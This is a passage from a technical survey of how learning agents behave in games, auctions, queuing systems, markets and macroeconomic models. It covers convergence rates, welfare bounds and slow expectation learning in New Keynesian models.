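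Even with resetting, current play can cycle for ever, as it does in one game with three actions for each player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a newer variant that divides its accumulated regrets by their overall size, so that the size sets how far the player moves. They prove that this size grows to a finite limit, so the steps stop shrinking, and that current play converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Near a unique equilibrium, it converges geometrically if the limiting step is below a threshold. They tested the variant on 216 random games and could measure the limiting step in 184. It met the condition in all 184, and the typical observed rate matched the predicted one almost exactly. The rate still depends on the game, as the example with delta shows it must.

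Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, obtain a geometric convergence rate for a variant of exponential weights that first computes a large hypothetical response and then makes a small actual update. In their experiments it converges about as fast as optimistic gradient steps, and sometimes faster. They also prove that it is not a no-regret rule, so although play settles quickly when both players use it, a player who uses it has no general protection against opponents who use other rules.

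### When players see only what they earned

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) turns average play into current play. Each player runs a learning rule in private and plays the average of the strategies that rule has produced so far. Current play therefore converges at the same rate as the private rules' average play.

To apply the private rule, a player needs to know how each action would have done against the rival's latest private strategy, but the player only ever faces the average of the rival's private strategies. Suppose an action earned 0.50 against that average after nine rounds and 0.52 after ten. The ten-round average contains the earlier nine strategies and one new one, so the action must earn 10 × 0.52 - 9 × 0.50 = 0.70 against the new one. If both players follow this scheme and see exact payoffs for every action, current play in zero-sum games comes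 within order 1/T of equilibrium after T rounds.

With bandit feedback the same arithmetic magnifies errors. If the player knows 0.52 only to within 0.01, that alone can put the 0.70 off by 0.1, and after 100 rounds the same error would be multiplied by 100. The player therefore has to keep its strategy fixed for longer and longer phases to measure payoffs more precisely. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(-1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses phases whose length grows like t³ in phase t. After t phases, about t⁴/4 rounds have passed and current play is within order 1/t of equilibrium, which gives a rate of T^(-1/4). The method covers continuous choices, such as how to divide traffic among routes, and assumes a player sees the payoff of its whole mix.

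Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Harder Path* that, with bandit feedback, no uncoupled rule can guarantee with high probability that current play approaches equilibrium much faster than T^(-1/4), whereas average play can achieve T^(-1/2). They also give two algorithms that achieve the T^(-1/4) rate up to logarithmic factors. A rough calculation shows why current play is slower. Suppose a player devotes a share g of its play to testing actions it would otherwise avoid. That puts current play off by an amount of order g. After T rounds the player has about gT tests, which measure the payoffs to within order (gT)^(-1/2). The two errors are equal when g is T^(-1/3), which is the best possible rate for the expected distance. A guarantee that holds in nearly every run has the slower rate of T^(-1/4). Average play converges faster because a few rounds of bad tests hardly affect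 an average.

Seeing the rival's action removes the penalty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games ...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current play converges at a rate of T^(-1/2) with high probability. The algorithm re-estimates the game from all pairs of actions and changes its strategy only about log T times. The table below compares the rates in zero-sum games, ignoring constants and logarithms.

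| What each player sees | Rate for current play | Rounds for a distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected payoff of every action | T^(-1) | 20 |
| Own payoff and the rival's action | T^(-1/2) | 400 |
| Own payoff only, on average over runs | T^(-1/3) | 8,000 |
| Own payoff only, in nearly every run | T^(-1/4) | 160,000 |

The actual numbers are larger because the constants grow with the number of actions, but the gaps between the rows matter for modelling. Firms can usually see their competitors' prices, and bidders in many online auctions learn the winning bid. A model in which players observe only their own payoffs may therefore make learning look hundreds of times slower than it needs to be. Price competition is not zero-sum, so the table is at best a guide to that case.

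### Bidders who learn

Auctions are neither zero-sum nor monotone in general, and the outcome learners reach depends on the payment rule. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study two bidders with fixed values who use learning software to bid against each other repeatedly. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value, known as the second price.

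Low regret alone does not guarantee that play settles at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the object at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability, and each wins half the time. Each earns about 0.271 on average. A bidder who always bid just over 0.73 would win every time and earn about 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better, so neither bidder has any regret. The average price is about 0.46, less than half the second-highest value of 1.

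Mean-based rules, which avoid actions with clearly worse past averages, cannot stay in this pattern. A bid of 0 wins only half of the ties at 0, so it earns 0.125 on average, while a bid just over 0.73 earns 0.27. A mean-based bidder therefore soon drops 0. Once both bidders have done so, the lowest remaining bid, 0.46, does badly for the same reason, and so on upwards. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders' play converges, the higher-value bidder wins almost always and pays the second price, up to the size of the bid increments. Based on simulations, they conjecture that the result holds for exponential weights without assuming convergence. When the two values were equal, convergence in their simulations was very slow.

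Hartline and colleagues report a 2022 result by Xiaotie Deng and co-authors: mean-based bidders with fixed values reach a Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction when at least two of them tie for the highest value. Competition between the tied bidders pushes the price up. A single strongest bidder faces less competition, because the weaker bidders lose whatever they do and have little reason to bid close to their values.

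The same indifference has a larger effect in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid. Learners can fail to settle on bidding their true values, even though doing so is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rival does. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 used exponential weights. The higher-value bidder won almost every auction, at an average price of about 0.27 instead of the 0.5 that truthful bidding would produce.

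Once the stronger bidder has learned to bid above 0.5, every bid the weaker one makes up to its value loses and earns zero. The weights on those bids stop changing, so the weaker bidder keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. The stronger bidder earns the same from every bid above 0.5, so it has no reason to move towards 1. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the stronger bidder's bids end up spread evenly between the two values. When the values are known, any pair of bids with the weaker bidder below 0.5 and the stronger above it is a Nash equilibrium. Play therefore does settle among equilibria, but the seller loses nearly half of the expected revenue. A user might also profit from misreporting its value to its own bidding software.

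Earlier work found that learners become truthful if they all first bid at random for long enough. During that phase the weaker bidder sometimes wins and learns what its bids are worth. Without this phase, the stronger bidder pulls ahead before the weaker one has had much chance to learn. A modeller who assumes truthful bidding is therefore also making an assumption about how the bidders started.

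Bids by learning algorithms may never settle in auctions for several advertising slots. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate a first-price auction for two slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, between bidders with equal values. In the only Nash equilibrium the bidders randomise independently, but the learners' bids keep rising and falling together. The auctioneer collects about 31 percent of the total value, compared with 33 percent in the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium therefore predicts revenue fairly well, although play never comes near it.

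## How good the outcomes are for society, and how soon

The bids for the two advertising slots never settled, yet the auctioneer collected nearly as much as in equilibrium. A modeller can often say how good the outcome of learning is without knowing what the players end up doing. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It divides the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest total cost a planner could arrange. In auctions, economists usually state it as the share of the best possible welfare, including the seller's revenue, that the worst equilibrium achieves.

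Suppose three drivers share six roads, and the delay on each road in minutes equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver has a short route and a long one:

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their short routes, each needs 2 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every A road has two drivers on it and each driver needs 5 minutes. A driver who then switched alone to the short route would spend 3 minutes on the A road and 2 on the B road, which is still 5 minutes. Everyone taking the long route is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its total travel time is 5/2 times the optimum.

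### From equilibria to learners

Tim Roughgarden noticed that many proofs about the price of anarchy have the same form, and he named the condition behind them smoothness. Let a be any combination of actions, a* the best one for society, and C the total cost. A game is (lambda, mu)-smooth if

Σ cost_i(a*_i, a_-i) ≤ lambda C(a*) + mu C(a).

The left side is the sum of the costs each player would have if it alone switched to its part in the best plan. The condition does not involve equilibrium.

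For linear delays, the inequality can be checked one road at a time. If a road has x drivers now and y drivers in the best plan, anyone who switches to it faces a delay of at most x + 1, so the road adds at most y(x + 1) to the left side. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x², where y² is the road's total delay in the best plan and x² is its total delay now. The inequality therefore holds with lambda equal to 5/3 and mu equal to 1/3. In the three-driver example, the two sides are equal on every road.

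At a Nash equilibrium no player gains by switching, so C(a) is at most the left side of the condition. Hence C(a) ≤ lambda C(a*) + mu C(a), and C(a) is at most lambda/(1 - mu) times the optimum, which is 5/2 here. Learners satisfy almost the same inequality. Over T rounds, each player's average cost exceeds what a*_i would have cost by at most its regret. If R is the sum of all the players' regrets per round, then

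average cost ≤ [lambda C(a*) + R]/(1 - mu).

The players don't need to know the best plan, because a player with low regret does almost as well as any fixed action would have done, including that player's part in the plan. The bound therefore holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the smoothness bound is exact for congestion games, but can be too pessimistic when the players' costs add up to more than the cost to society.

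Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted the argument to auctions. In a first-price auction, let v be the highest value and p the highest bid in a round, which is also the revenue. Suppose the bidder with value v had instead drawn its bid x at random between 0 and (1 - 1/e)v, with density 1/(v - x). It would have gained v - x whenever x exceeded p. The density cancels this gain exactly, so the average gain is at least (1 - 1/e)v - p. The bidder's actual average payoff is at least this much, less its regret. Every other bidder could have bid zero, so its average payoff is at least minus its regret. Adding up all payoffs and the revenue cancels p and leaves

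average welfare ≥ (1 - 1/e)v - R.

Learners therefore achieve at least 63.2 percent of the best possible welfare, minus their summed regret. The random bid depends only on the bidder's own value, so the argument also works when values are private and change from round to round. Hartline and colleagues prove that the welfare bound for every smooth auction still holds in that case. For all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, the bound is half of the best possible welfare.

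The first-price auction has sharper bounds. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e² Efficient* (2022) proves that Bayes-Nash equilibria achieve at least 86.5 percent of the best possible welfare, and that this guarantee cannot be improved. That proof does not cover learners. For learners with fixed values who never bid above them, Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan showed in 2016 that the best possible guarantee is about 81 percent, again before subtracting regret.

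### Ten bidders and a hundred bids

Suppose ten bidders each choose among 100 possible bids, and the best possible welfare is 1. With exponential weights and full feedback, each bidder's average regret per round is at most 2 sqrt((ln 100)/10,000), or 0.043, after 10,000 rounds. The ten bidders' combined regret is then at most 0.43, so average welfare is at least 0.632 - 0.43, or about 0.20. After a million rounds the guarantee rises to about 0.59. Restricting bids to steps of 0.01 can lower these guarantees by up to another 0.01. If bidders see only their own payoffs and use Exp3, the bound guarantees nothing after 10,000 rounds and about 0.07 after a million.

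For a single object, the guarantee of 0.20 is far too low. A bidder who never bids above its value never has a negative payoff, so the nine bidders with lower values cannot lower the total. Only the strongest bidder's regret then counts, and the guarantee is already 0.59 after 10,000 rounds. With many objects, the best allocation gives objects to several bidders, so more of the regrets count.

A different analysis helps in general. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, compare each player with slightly less than the best fixed action would have earned. The earlier proof for exponential weights shows that a player's total payoff is at least (1 - eta) times the best action's total, minus (ln k)/eta. In the auction with n bidders this gives

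average welfare ≥ (1 - eta) × 0.632 - n (ln k)/(eta T).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the ten bidders are guaranteed 0.52 after 10,000 rounds and 0.57 after a million. The long-run bound is a tenth lower, at 0.57 instead of 0.63, but the loss from learning shrinks like 1/T. Players only need to know what each bid would have earned against their rivals' actual bids, whereas the 1/T rates for optimistic rules require exact expected payoffs. Foster and colleagues also give a version for players who see only their own payoffs. The faster guarantee is probably more useful for real markets, since a modeller seldom cares about the difference between the two long-run bounds.

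All of these bounds assume low regret. The survey *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) lists as an open question whether learning rules that may not have low regret, such as fictitious play, also achieve good welfare in these auctions.

### When the players change

The argument compares what each player does with its part in one best plan. When players come and go, that plan changes, and a single newcomer can change everyone's part in it. Suppose bidder 1 would be happy with item 1 or 2, bidder 2 with item 2 or 3, and so on, and each has the lower-numbered item. If a newcomer wants only item 1, the best plan gives every existing bidder their higher-numbered item.

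Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, let each player leave with probability p per round and allow an adversary to choose the replacement. They change the argument in two ways. First, players must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, which requires learning rules that discount the distant past. Second, the comparison plan must be stable, even if it is not quite the best. In the example, a planner could leave the existing pairs alone and give the newcomer any free item it wants. In the worst case this fills only half as many wants as the best plan, but almost nobody's item changes when a player arrives.

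When each bidder wants one item, this loses another factor of 2 beyond the 2 from the smoothness argument, so learners achieve about a quarter of the best welfare. The permitted turnover depends on the range of the bidders' values but not on the number of bidders. In large markets, Lykouris and colleagues find better stable plans with algorithms from differential privacy, a field that designs calculations whose results barely depend on any one person's data. These plans raise the share of the best welfare to nearly a half, and in congestion games with linear delays they keep the total delay near 5/2 times the minimum.

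The permitted turnover in these large markets is of order epsilon^5 divided by a power of ln n, where epsilon is the extra loss the modeller tolerates. For an epsilon of 0.1, that is at most about 1 in 100,000 per round, ignoring constants. If the market announced every arrival, players could restart their learning each time, which would allow about the same turnover among 1,000 players. The more elaborate method helps only in much larger populations, where restarts would be too frequent.

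### Queues that carry over a backlog

When a network fails to deliver a data packet, the packet returns in the next round and adds to the congestion, unlike a traffic jam that clears overnight. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies this problem for routers that compete for servers. Each round, router i receives a packet with probability lambda_i, and every router with a backlog sends its oldest packet to one server. Server j tries only the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with probability mu_j. Unprocessed packets return to their routers. Because each round's game depends on the last, the right measure of the outcome is whether the backlog stays bounded, not welfare per round.

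No-regret routers keep the backlog bounded if a central scheduler could handle twice the actual arrivals, and no smaller margin is always enough. Roughly, only other old packets can block an old packet. If old packets occupy the fast servers at least half the time, those servers clear at least half their capacity, which exceeds the arrivals. Otherwise, some fast server is free of old packets at least half the time. A router with old packets could use that server to clear them at half the server's speed or more, so a no-regret router must already be clearing packets at least that fast.

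The priority for old packets is essential. If servers pick packets at random, routers with few packets can crowd the fast servers and leave busy routers with too little service. Gaitonde and Tardos show that the necessary margin then grows with the number of routers.

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) explain in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* why learners with no regret can still be short-sighted. Two routers each receive 0.51 packets per round on average, and the servers succeed with probabilities 1 and 0.49. If both routers always use the fast server, each clears 0.50 packets per round. A router that switched to the slow server would clear only 0.49, so neither has any regret. But 1.02 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves, so after 10,000 rounds about 200 packets are waiting.

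If one router sent a little over 4 percent of its packets to the slow server, the system would clear more packets than it receives. That router loses 0.01 packets each time it uses the slow server. In return, it faces a rival with a shorter backlog, and its own packets, which have aged, get priority at the fast server more often. Regret leaves out this benefit because it compares actions while holding the history fixed.

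When routers choose a fixed random mix of servers to maximise their long-run clearing rate, a margin of e/(e - 1), about 1.58, is enough. No smaller margin works in general. If many routers spread their packets evenly at random over the same number of equally fast servers, a share 1/e of the servers receives nothing, and only 63 percent of the capacity is used. This result concerns Nash equilibria and does not cover how patient routers would find their strategies or how long that would take.

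Real servers can usually hold a few packets. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, give each server room for one packet and remove the priority for old packets. They prove that if no router receives a packet in more than half of the rounds, a margin of 3 is enough and some cases need 2. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, find that the exact margin is 1/(1 - lambda) when no router's arrival rate exceeds lambda. That is 2 for a rate of one half and about 1.05 for a rate of 0.05.

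One router with many slow servers is enough to show where this comes from. Let the servers' success probabilities add up to S.

1. The router can spread its packets so that every server accepts them with the same probability x. It then has no regret.
2. A server that receives packets in a fraction f of rounds and clears them with probability mu is free a fraction mu/(mu + f) of the time. Setting this equal to x gives f = mu(1 - x)/x.
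3. The fractions f add up to 1, so S(1 - x)/x = 1, and x = S/(1 + S).
4. The backlog stays bounded only if x exceeds lambda, which means that S must exceed lambda/(1 - lambda).

A scheduler that could see which servers were free would need S only slightly above lambda. The loss comes from the router sending to busy servers, and this rarely happens when a router seldom has anything to send. In a data centre with many small senders, uncoordinated learning therefore needs almost no spare capacity.

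### Markets that reach the optimum

In some markets, learners reach an efficient outcome, with no constant-factor loss in efficiency. A Fisher market has one unit of each good and buyers with fixed budgets who get no value from unspent money. In its competitive equilibrium, every buyer spends its budget as well as it can at the current prices, and total demand for each good equals its supply. No buyer could then be made better off without making another worse off.

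Under a rule called proportional response, buyers need no forecasts of prices. Each round:

1. Every buyer divides its budget among the goods.
2. Each good goes to the buyers in proportion to what they spent on it, so its price is the total spending on it.
3. Every buyer divides its next budget in proportion to the benefit it just got from each good.

Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 1. Buyer 1 values good 1 at 2 and good 2 at 1, and buyer 2 values both at 1. In equilibrium both prices are 1, buyer 1 gets good 1 and buyer 2 gets good 2. If both start by splitting their budgets evenly, each gets half of each good. Buyer 1 received two thirds of its benefit from good 1, so it next spends two thirds of its budget there, and the price of good 1 rises to 1.167. Buyer 2 now gets less of good 1 for its money and gradually shifts its spending to good 2. The price of good 1 is 1.079 after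 ten updates and about 1.005 after a hundred. From then on the error halves whenever the number of updates doubles, a rate of 1/T.

The rule works because all the buyers unknowingly take steps down the same function, much as players in a potential game climb the same potential. *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019) credits this interpretation to Benjamin Birnbaum, Nikhil Devanur and Lin Xiao in 2011. *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2018) bounds how far the function is from its minimum after T rounds. With n buyers and m goods, the distance is at most ln(nm)/T if utilities are linear, total budgets are scaled to 1, and buyers start by splitting their budgets evenly across goods. For 100 buyers and 100 goods, this bound falls to about 0.01 after 920 rounds. When goods are imperfect substitutes for every buyer, convergence is geometric.

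The rule can fail when goods are complements. In one example, two buyers with identical tastes divide their budgets between two goods. One spends a quarter on the first good and three quarters on the second, the other does the reverse, and they swap these proportions every round forever. A modified rule in which buyers respond to last round's prices fixes this. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2025) extends the original rule to a much wider class of substitutes. Average prices still approach equilibrium at rate 1/T, and allocations also converge, though without a known rate. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) applies the rule to Lindahl equilibrium, the counterpart of competitive equilibrium for public goods. None of these results covers a buyer large enough to gain by deliberately moving prices.

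### Rules that search for the best outcome

Some learning rules are designed to reach efficient outcomes in nearly any game, using only each player's own payoffs. In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010), each player's behaviour depends on a mood. For example, a content commuter takes the usual road and occasionally tries another. If the usual journey gets worse two days in a row, the commuter becomes discontent and tries roads at random, and is more likely to settle on a better one. In games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and barring coincidences in the payoffs, players spend most of their time at an efficient equilibrium of this kind, but play never converges because they keep experimenting.

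Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, maximise the sum of payoffs without requiring the outcome to be an equilibrium. Their example is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways that engineers understand poorly. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number epsilon controls the noise. Content players experiment with probability epsilon^c, where c must exceed the number of players n. Discontent players choose at random and become content with probability epsilon^(1 - u) after a payoff of u.

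Every settled outcome is about equally hard to leave, since one experiment can unsettle all the players. But the chance of settling on an outcome with total payoff W is of order epsilon^(n - W). If epsilon is 0.01, an outcome whose total payoff is 0.5 higher than another's is played about ten times as often. As epsilon shrinks, players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff.

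The drawback is an extremely long wait. With ten players and an epsilon of 0.01, each content player experiments less than once in 10^20 rounds. If the group settles on a mediocre outcome, more than 10^19 rounds pass on average before anyone tries something else. *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* (Menon and Baras, 2013) gives convergence guarantees that the original rule lacked, but a guarantee of eventual convergence does not shorten these waits. Pradelski and Young present their own rule as one that engineers could build into devices, and do not claim that people behave this way.

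### People who never explore

Someone who chooses a medical treatment only once has no reason to try an unproven one for the benefit of later patients. Suppose treatment A works in either 80 or 30 percent of cases and treatment B in either 90 or 10 percent, each with even odds. A has the better average, 55 percent against 50, so the first patients choose A. If A turns out to work in 80 percent of cases and everyone can see this, nobody ever tries B, even though there is an even chance that B is better. If B is better, every patient's chance of success is 10 percentage points lower than it could have been, so average regret does not vanish.

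A planner who sees all the results and makes private recommendations can prevent this. Once it knows how good A is, it recommends B to everyone if A is bad, and to a randomly chosen fraction q of patients if A is good. A patient who hears "B" cannot tell which case applies. Taking B instead of A gains 0.2 on average if A is bad and loses 0.3 if A is good, so following the advice is worthwhile as long as 0.2 - 0.3q ≥ 0, or q ≤ 2/3. The planner can therefore send up to two thirds of patients to B when A is good, until it knows which treatment is better.

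Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry developed this idea in 2014. A year later Mansour, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Syrgkanis showed that, under conditions on patients' beliefs, a planner can turn any bandit rule into recommendations that patients want to follow. This increases regret only by a constant factor, so regret can still fall like T^(-1/2). The constant depends on the beliefs and is large when patients start out strongly favouring one option.

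Platforms often publish reviews for everyone instead of advising people one by one. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li 2025, revised October 2026) studies this case for customers with different tastes choosing between two products. Under full transparency, there is always some chance that society abandons a good product too early. Clear good news about one product does the most harm, because it draws away customers who would have tested the other. Reviews that only rarely reveal that a product is bad work much better, because people then slowly grow more optimistic about both products together.

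A platform can also withhold all reviews for a long time and then publish everything. Koh and Li prove that this gets arbitrarily close to efficiency if both products attract some customers at the start. If everyone starts with the same product, no public disclosure policy can get arbitrarily close. In the treatment example, a planner limited to one public announcement could get B tried with probability at most 5/6. To achieve this, the planner would announce "B" always if A were bad and two thirds of the time if A were good. In the remaining cases, everybody knows that A is good and B stays untested.

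Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, find a stricter limit when people see what others chose but not how it turned out. Each person also has a private signal about which of two options is right. The planner decides what to reveal about past choices and can subsidise either option. It wants the expected number of wrong choices over all time to be finite, which is far more demanding than vanishing average regret. For a broad class of signals, they prove that if people would not reach this goal without the planner, no disclosure policy can achieve it, even with subsidies from a finite budget.

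Good advice makes people ignore their own signals, so the planner learns nothing new from their choices. Subsidizing the unpopular option restores some of that information, but the subsidy has to grow as people become more confident in the popular one. Hardly anyone accepts it by then, so a planner with unlimited funds can reach the goal while paying out as little as it likes.

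## Households and firms that learn to forecast prices

A patient who picks a treatment does not change how well it works. People who forecast a price do change it, because they buy and sell according to their forecasts. In the simplest model of this, the price in period t is

p_t = a + b p^e_t + noise,

where p^e_t is the price people expected and b measures how far expectations fulfil themselves. In Muth's market b is negative, because expecting a high price raises supply. In a market for houses or shares, buyers who expect a high price bid more, so b is positive. An expectation comes true on average only if it equals a/(1 - b), which is the rational expectations equilibrium.

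Suppose people know neither a nor b, and forecast with the average of past prices. They can update this average, m, without storing the whole record:

m_t = m_(t-1) + (1/t)(p_t - m_(t-1)),

where t counts observations, including the starting guess, and the fraction 1/t is called the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the equilibrium price is 2. Ignoring noise, people who start by expecting 3 see a price of 2.5 and revise their forecast to 2.75. That forecast produces a price of 2.375, and they revise to 2.625. Every new price is closer to the equilibrium than the forecast behind it, but the average still includes the earlier prices, which earlier forecasts had inflated.

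Forecasting with an average of past prices is the simplest case of least-squares learning, in which people forecast with a regression and re-estimate it on past data each period. An average is a regression with only a constant. Forecasters who also use fuel costs, for example, estimate a coefficient for them in the same recursive way.

### When beliefs reach the equilibrium

Substituting the price equation into the update gives

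m_t = m_(t-1) + (1/t)[a + b m_(t-1) - m_(t-1) + noise].

Apart from the noise, the bracket is zero only at the equilibrium. The forecasters are therefore searching for the zero of a function that they can observe only with error. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied this problem in 1951 and called their method stochastic approximation. It works under two standard conditions on the gains:

- The gains must add up to infinity, so that the forecast can travel any distance. If b is 0.5 and people use gains of 1/t² from the second observation on, about 72 percent of the initial error remains forever.
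- The squares of the gains must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. With a constant gain of 0.1 and the same b, the forecast never settles, and keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about a third of the noise's.

Gains of 1/t meet both conditions. The proof that Q-learning converges also needs them.

When the gains are small, many updates pass before the forecast moves much, and the noise in them largely cancels. The forecast then follows a differential equation,

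dm/ds = a + b m - m,

in which the clock s advances by 1/t in period t. The term a + b m is the average price that a forecast of m produces, so the forecast always moves towards the price it causes. It reaches the equilibrium if b is below 1 and moves away if b is above 1. Economists call an equilibrium that passes this test expectationally stable, or E-stable. With several variables or coefficients to learn, the equation has a matrix in place of b, and the test is that the real parts of all its eigenvalues are below 1.

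Margaret Bray showed in 1982 that least-squares learners in an asset market can reach a rational expectations equilibrium. In 1989 Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent used stochastic approximation to derive a differential equation that approximates the learning process in a broad class of models. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja's 2001 book developed E-stability into a general method for testing whether people could learn an equilibrium. Modellers also use this test to choose among equilibria when a model has several, on the grounds that people would not learn an unstable one.

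The test puts no lower limit on b. The four Cournot firms that overshot had b = -1.5. If they had responded to the average of past output instead of the previous round's output, their error would have fallen to about 4 percent of its initial size after two rounds.

### How long it takes

The differential equation also shows how fast the error shrinks. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t is roughly ln t, so t periods correspond to a time s of only about ln t in the differential equation. The error shrinks like e^(-(1-b)s), which is therefore roughly t^(-(1-b)).

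| b | Initial error left after 100 periods | Periods until 10 percent is left |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.1 percent | 5 |
| 0 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 percent | 100 |
| 0.8 | 40 percent | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 63 percent | 10 billion |

With b at 0.9, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many periods as have already passed. These figures leave out a constant, which is close to 1 if the starting guess counts as a single observation. If the starting guess counts as fifty observations, people with b at 0.5 need about 5,000 periods, instead of 100, to reduce the error to 10 percent of its initial size.

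Noise adds a second error, because people also learn from random price movements. If b is below 1/2, this error shrinks at the usual statistical rate of t^(-1/2), but its variance is 1/(1 - 2b) times what it would be if forecasts had no effect on prices. At b = 0.4, forecasters therefore need five times as much data for the same accuracy. If b is above 1/2, early random movements feed back into later prices, and their effect fades only like t^(-(1-b)), as slowly as the initial error. A market can therefore be E-stable and still have no finite-time guarantee that is useful in practice.

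### Slow learning in models of the whole economy

In *Slow Learning*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2026) extend the speed result to nonlinear models with many variables and no noise, to find out how large b is in the models that central banks use. Their b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the map from beliefs to outcomes, measured at the equilibrium. If b is below 1 and beliefs start near enough to the equilibrium, the error shrinks at least about as fast as t^(-(1-b)), and for many starting beliefs no faster. Beliefs converge faster from some special starting points, but in linear models a tiny change to the starting point restores the slow rate. At the slow rate, closing two thirds of the initial gap takes about 3^(1/(1-b)) periods.

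They apply this to New Keynesian models, in which firms and unions can change prices and wages only occasionally and a central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. In the simple version, each price and wage has an 85 percent chance of staying fixed in any quarter. The central bank raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by 0.25 points for each percent that output is above normal. People already know how the economy responds to its own past and have to learn only the average levels of inflation, consumption and wages.

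| Model | b | Quarters to close two thirds of the gap, by the formula | By simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.84 | 881 | 2,343 |
| Simple model, flexible wages | 0.26 | 5 | 6 |
| Simple model, response to inflation of 2.5 | 0.55 | 12 | 24 |
| Simple model, response to output of 0.125 | 0.71 | 42 | 101 |
| Larger model | 0.89 | 33,100 | 89,800 |
| Larger model, flexible wages | 0.64 | 22 | 48 |
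| Simple model, interest rate stuck at zero | 0.92 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million |

The larger model adds investment, habits in consumption and gradual changes in interest rates, and economists have fitted it to US data. Its 33,100 quarters are about 8,300 years, so the "roughly 800 years" in the paper's text does not match the paper's own figure.

Sticky wages matter most, because they turn expected inflation into actual inflation. A union that expects prices to rise, and knows it may be unable to change its wage for a while, asks for a higher wage now. This raises firms' costs, so they raise their prices. People then see roughly the inflation they expected and have little reason to revise their beliefs. A central bank that responds strongly to inflation stops this cycle by raising interest rates and cooling demand. Responding to output weakens this effect, because output is low in the slowest-fading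 pattern of mistaken beliefs, in which people expect high inflation and low consumption.

When the interest rate is stuck at zero, the central bank cannot respond to shocks by changing it. Christiano and colleagues study a shock that makes people want to save more and has an 80 percent chance of continuing each quarter, so it lasts five quarters on average. Wages are flexible in this version, which would normally make learning quick. But firms that expect prices to fall cut their own, the real interest rate rises and demand drops, so prices do fall. People would take hundreds of thousands of years to learn the equilibrium, far longer than the episode lasts.

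In the rational expectations equilibrium, an extra dollar of government purchases during such an episode raises output by 3.95 dollars, because people expect the spending to cause inflation, which lowers the real interest rate and encourages them to consume. Learners base their inflation forecasts partly on the past, so their expectations barely change and output rises by about one dollar. A promise to keep the interest rate at zero for one quarter after the shock ends has a large effect under rational expectations and very little under learning. Christiano and colleagues conclude that policy analysis based on rational expectations can be very misleading when learning is slow.

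The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. The formula gives a wait of 22,000 quarters when b is exactly 0.89 and 59,000 when it is 0.90. The central bank's rule matters even more. In the larger model, halving its response to output cuts the wait from 33,100 quarters to 376, and removing the response cuts it to about a year. Economists disagree about the size of that response, which should lead to different estimates of how slow learning is.

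The result also depends on the 1/t gain, which gives a price from decades ago as much weight as today's. Christiano and colleagues choose it because a Bayesian who believes that the average levels never change would use it. A person who suspects that the economy changes would give recent data more weight. With a constant gain of 0.02 and b at 0.89, two thirds of the gap closes in about 500 quarters, or 125 years, and these forecasts never settle completely. A different gain therefore makes learning much faster, but it still doesn't justify assuming rational expectations in the larger model.

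Slow convergence does little harm if people start close to the equilibrium, and the formula gives only the share of the initial gap that remains. Slow convergence matters most after an unfamiliar event such as the zero-interest episode, when beliefs based on normal times are far from the new equilibrium. The evidence for slow learning in such episodes is strong, since Christiano and colleagues also find it in the full nonlinear model and when they assume people take into account that they will go on learning.

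### Forecasting with the wrong model

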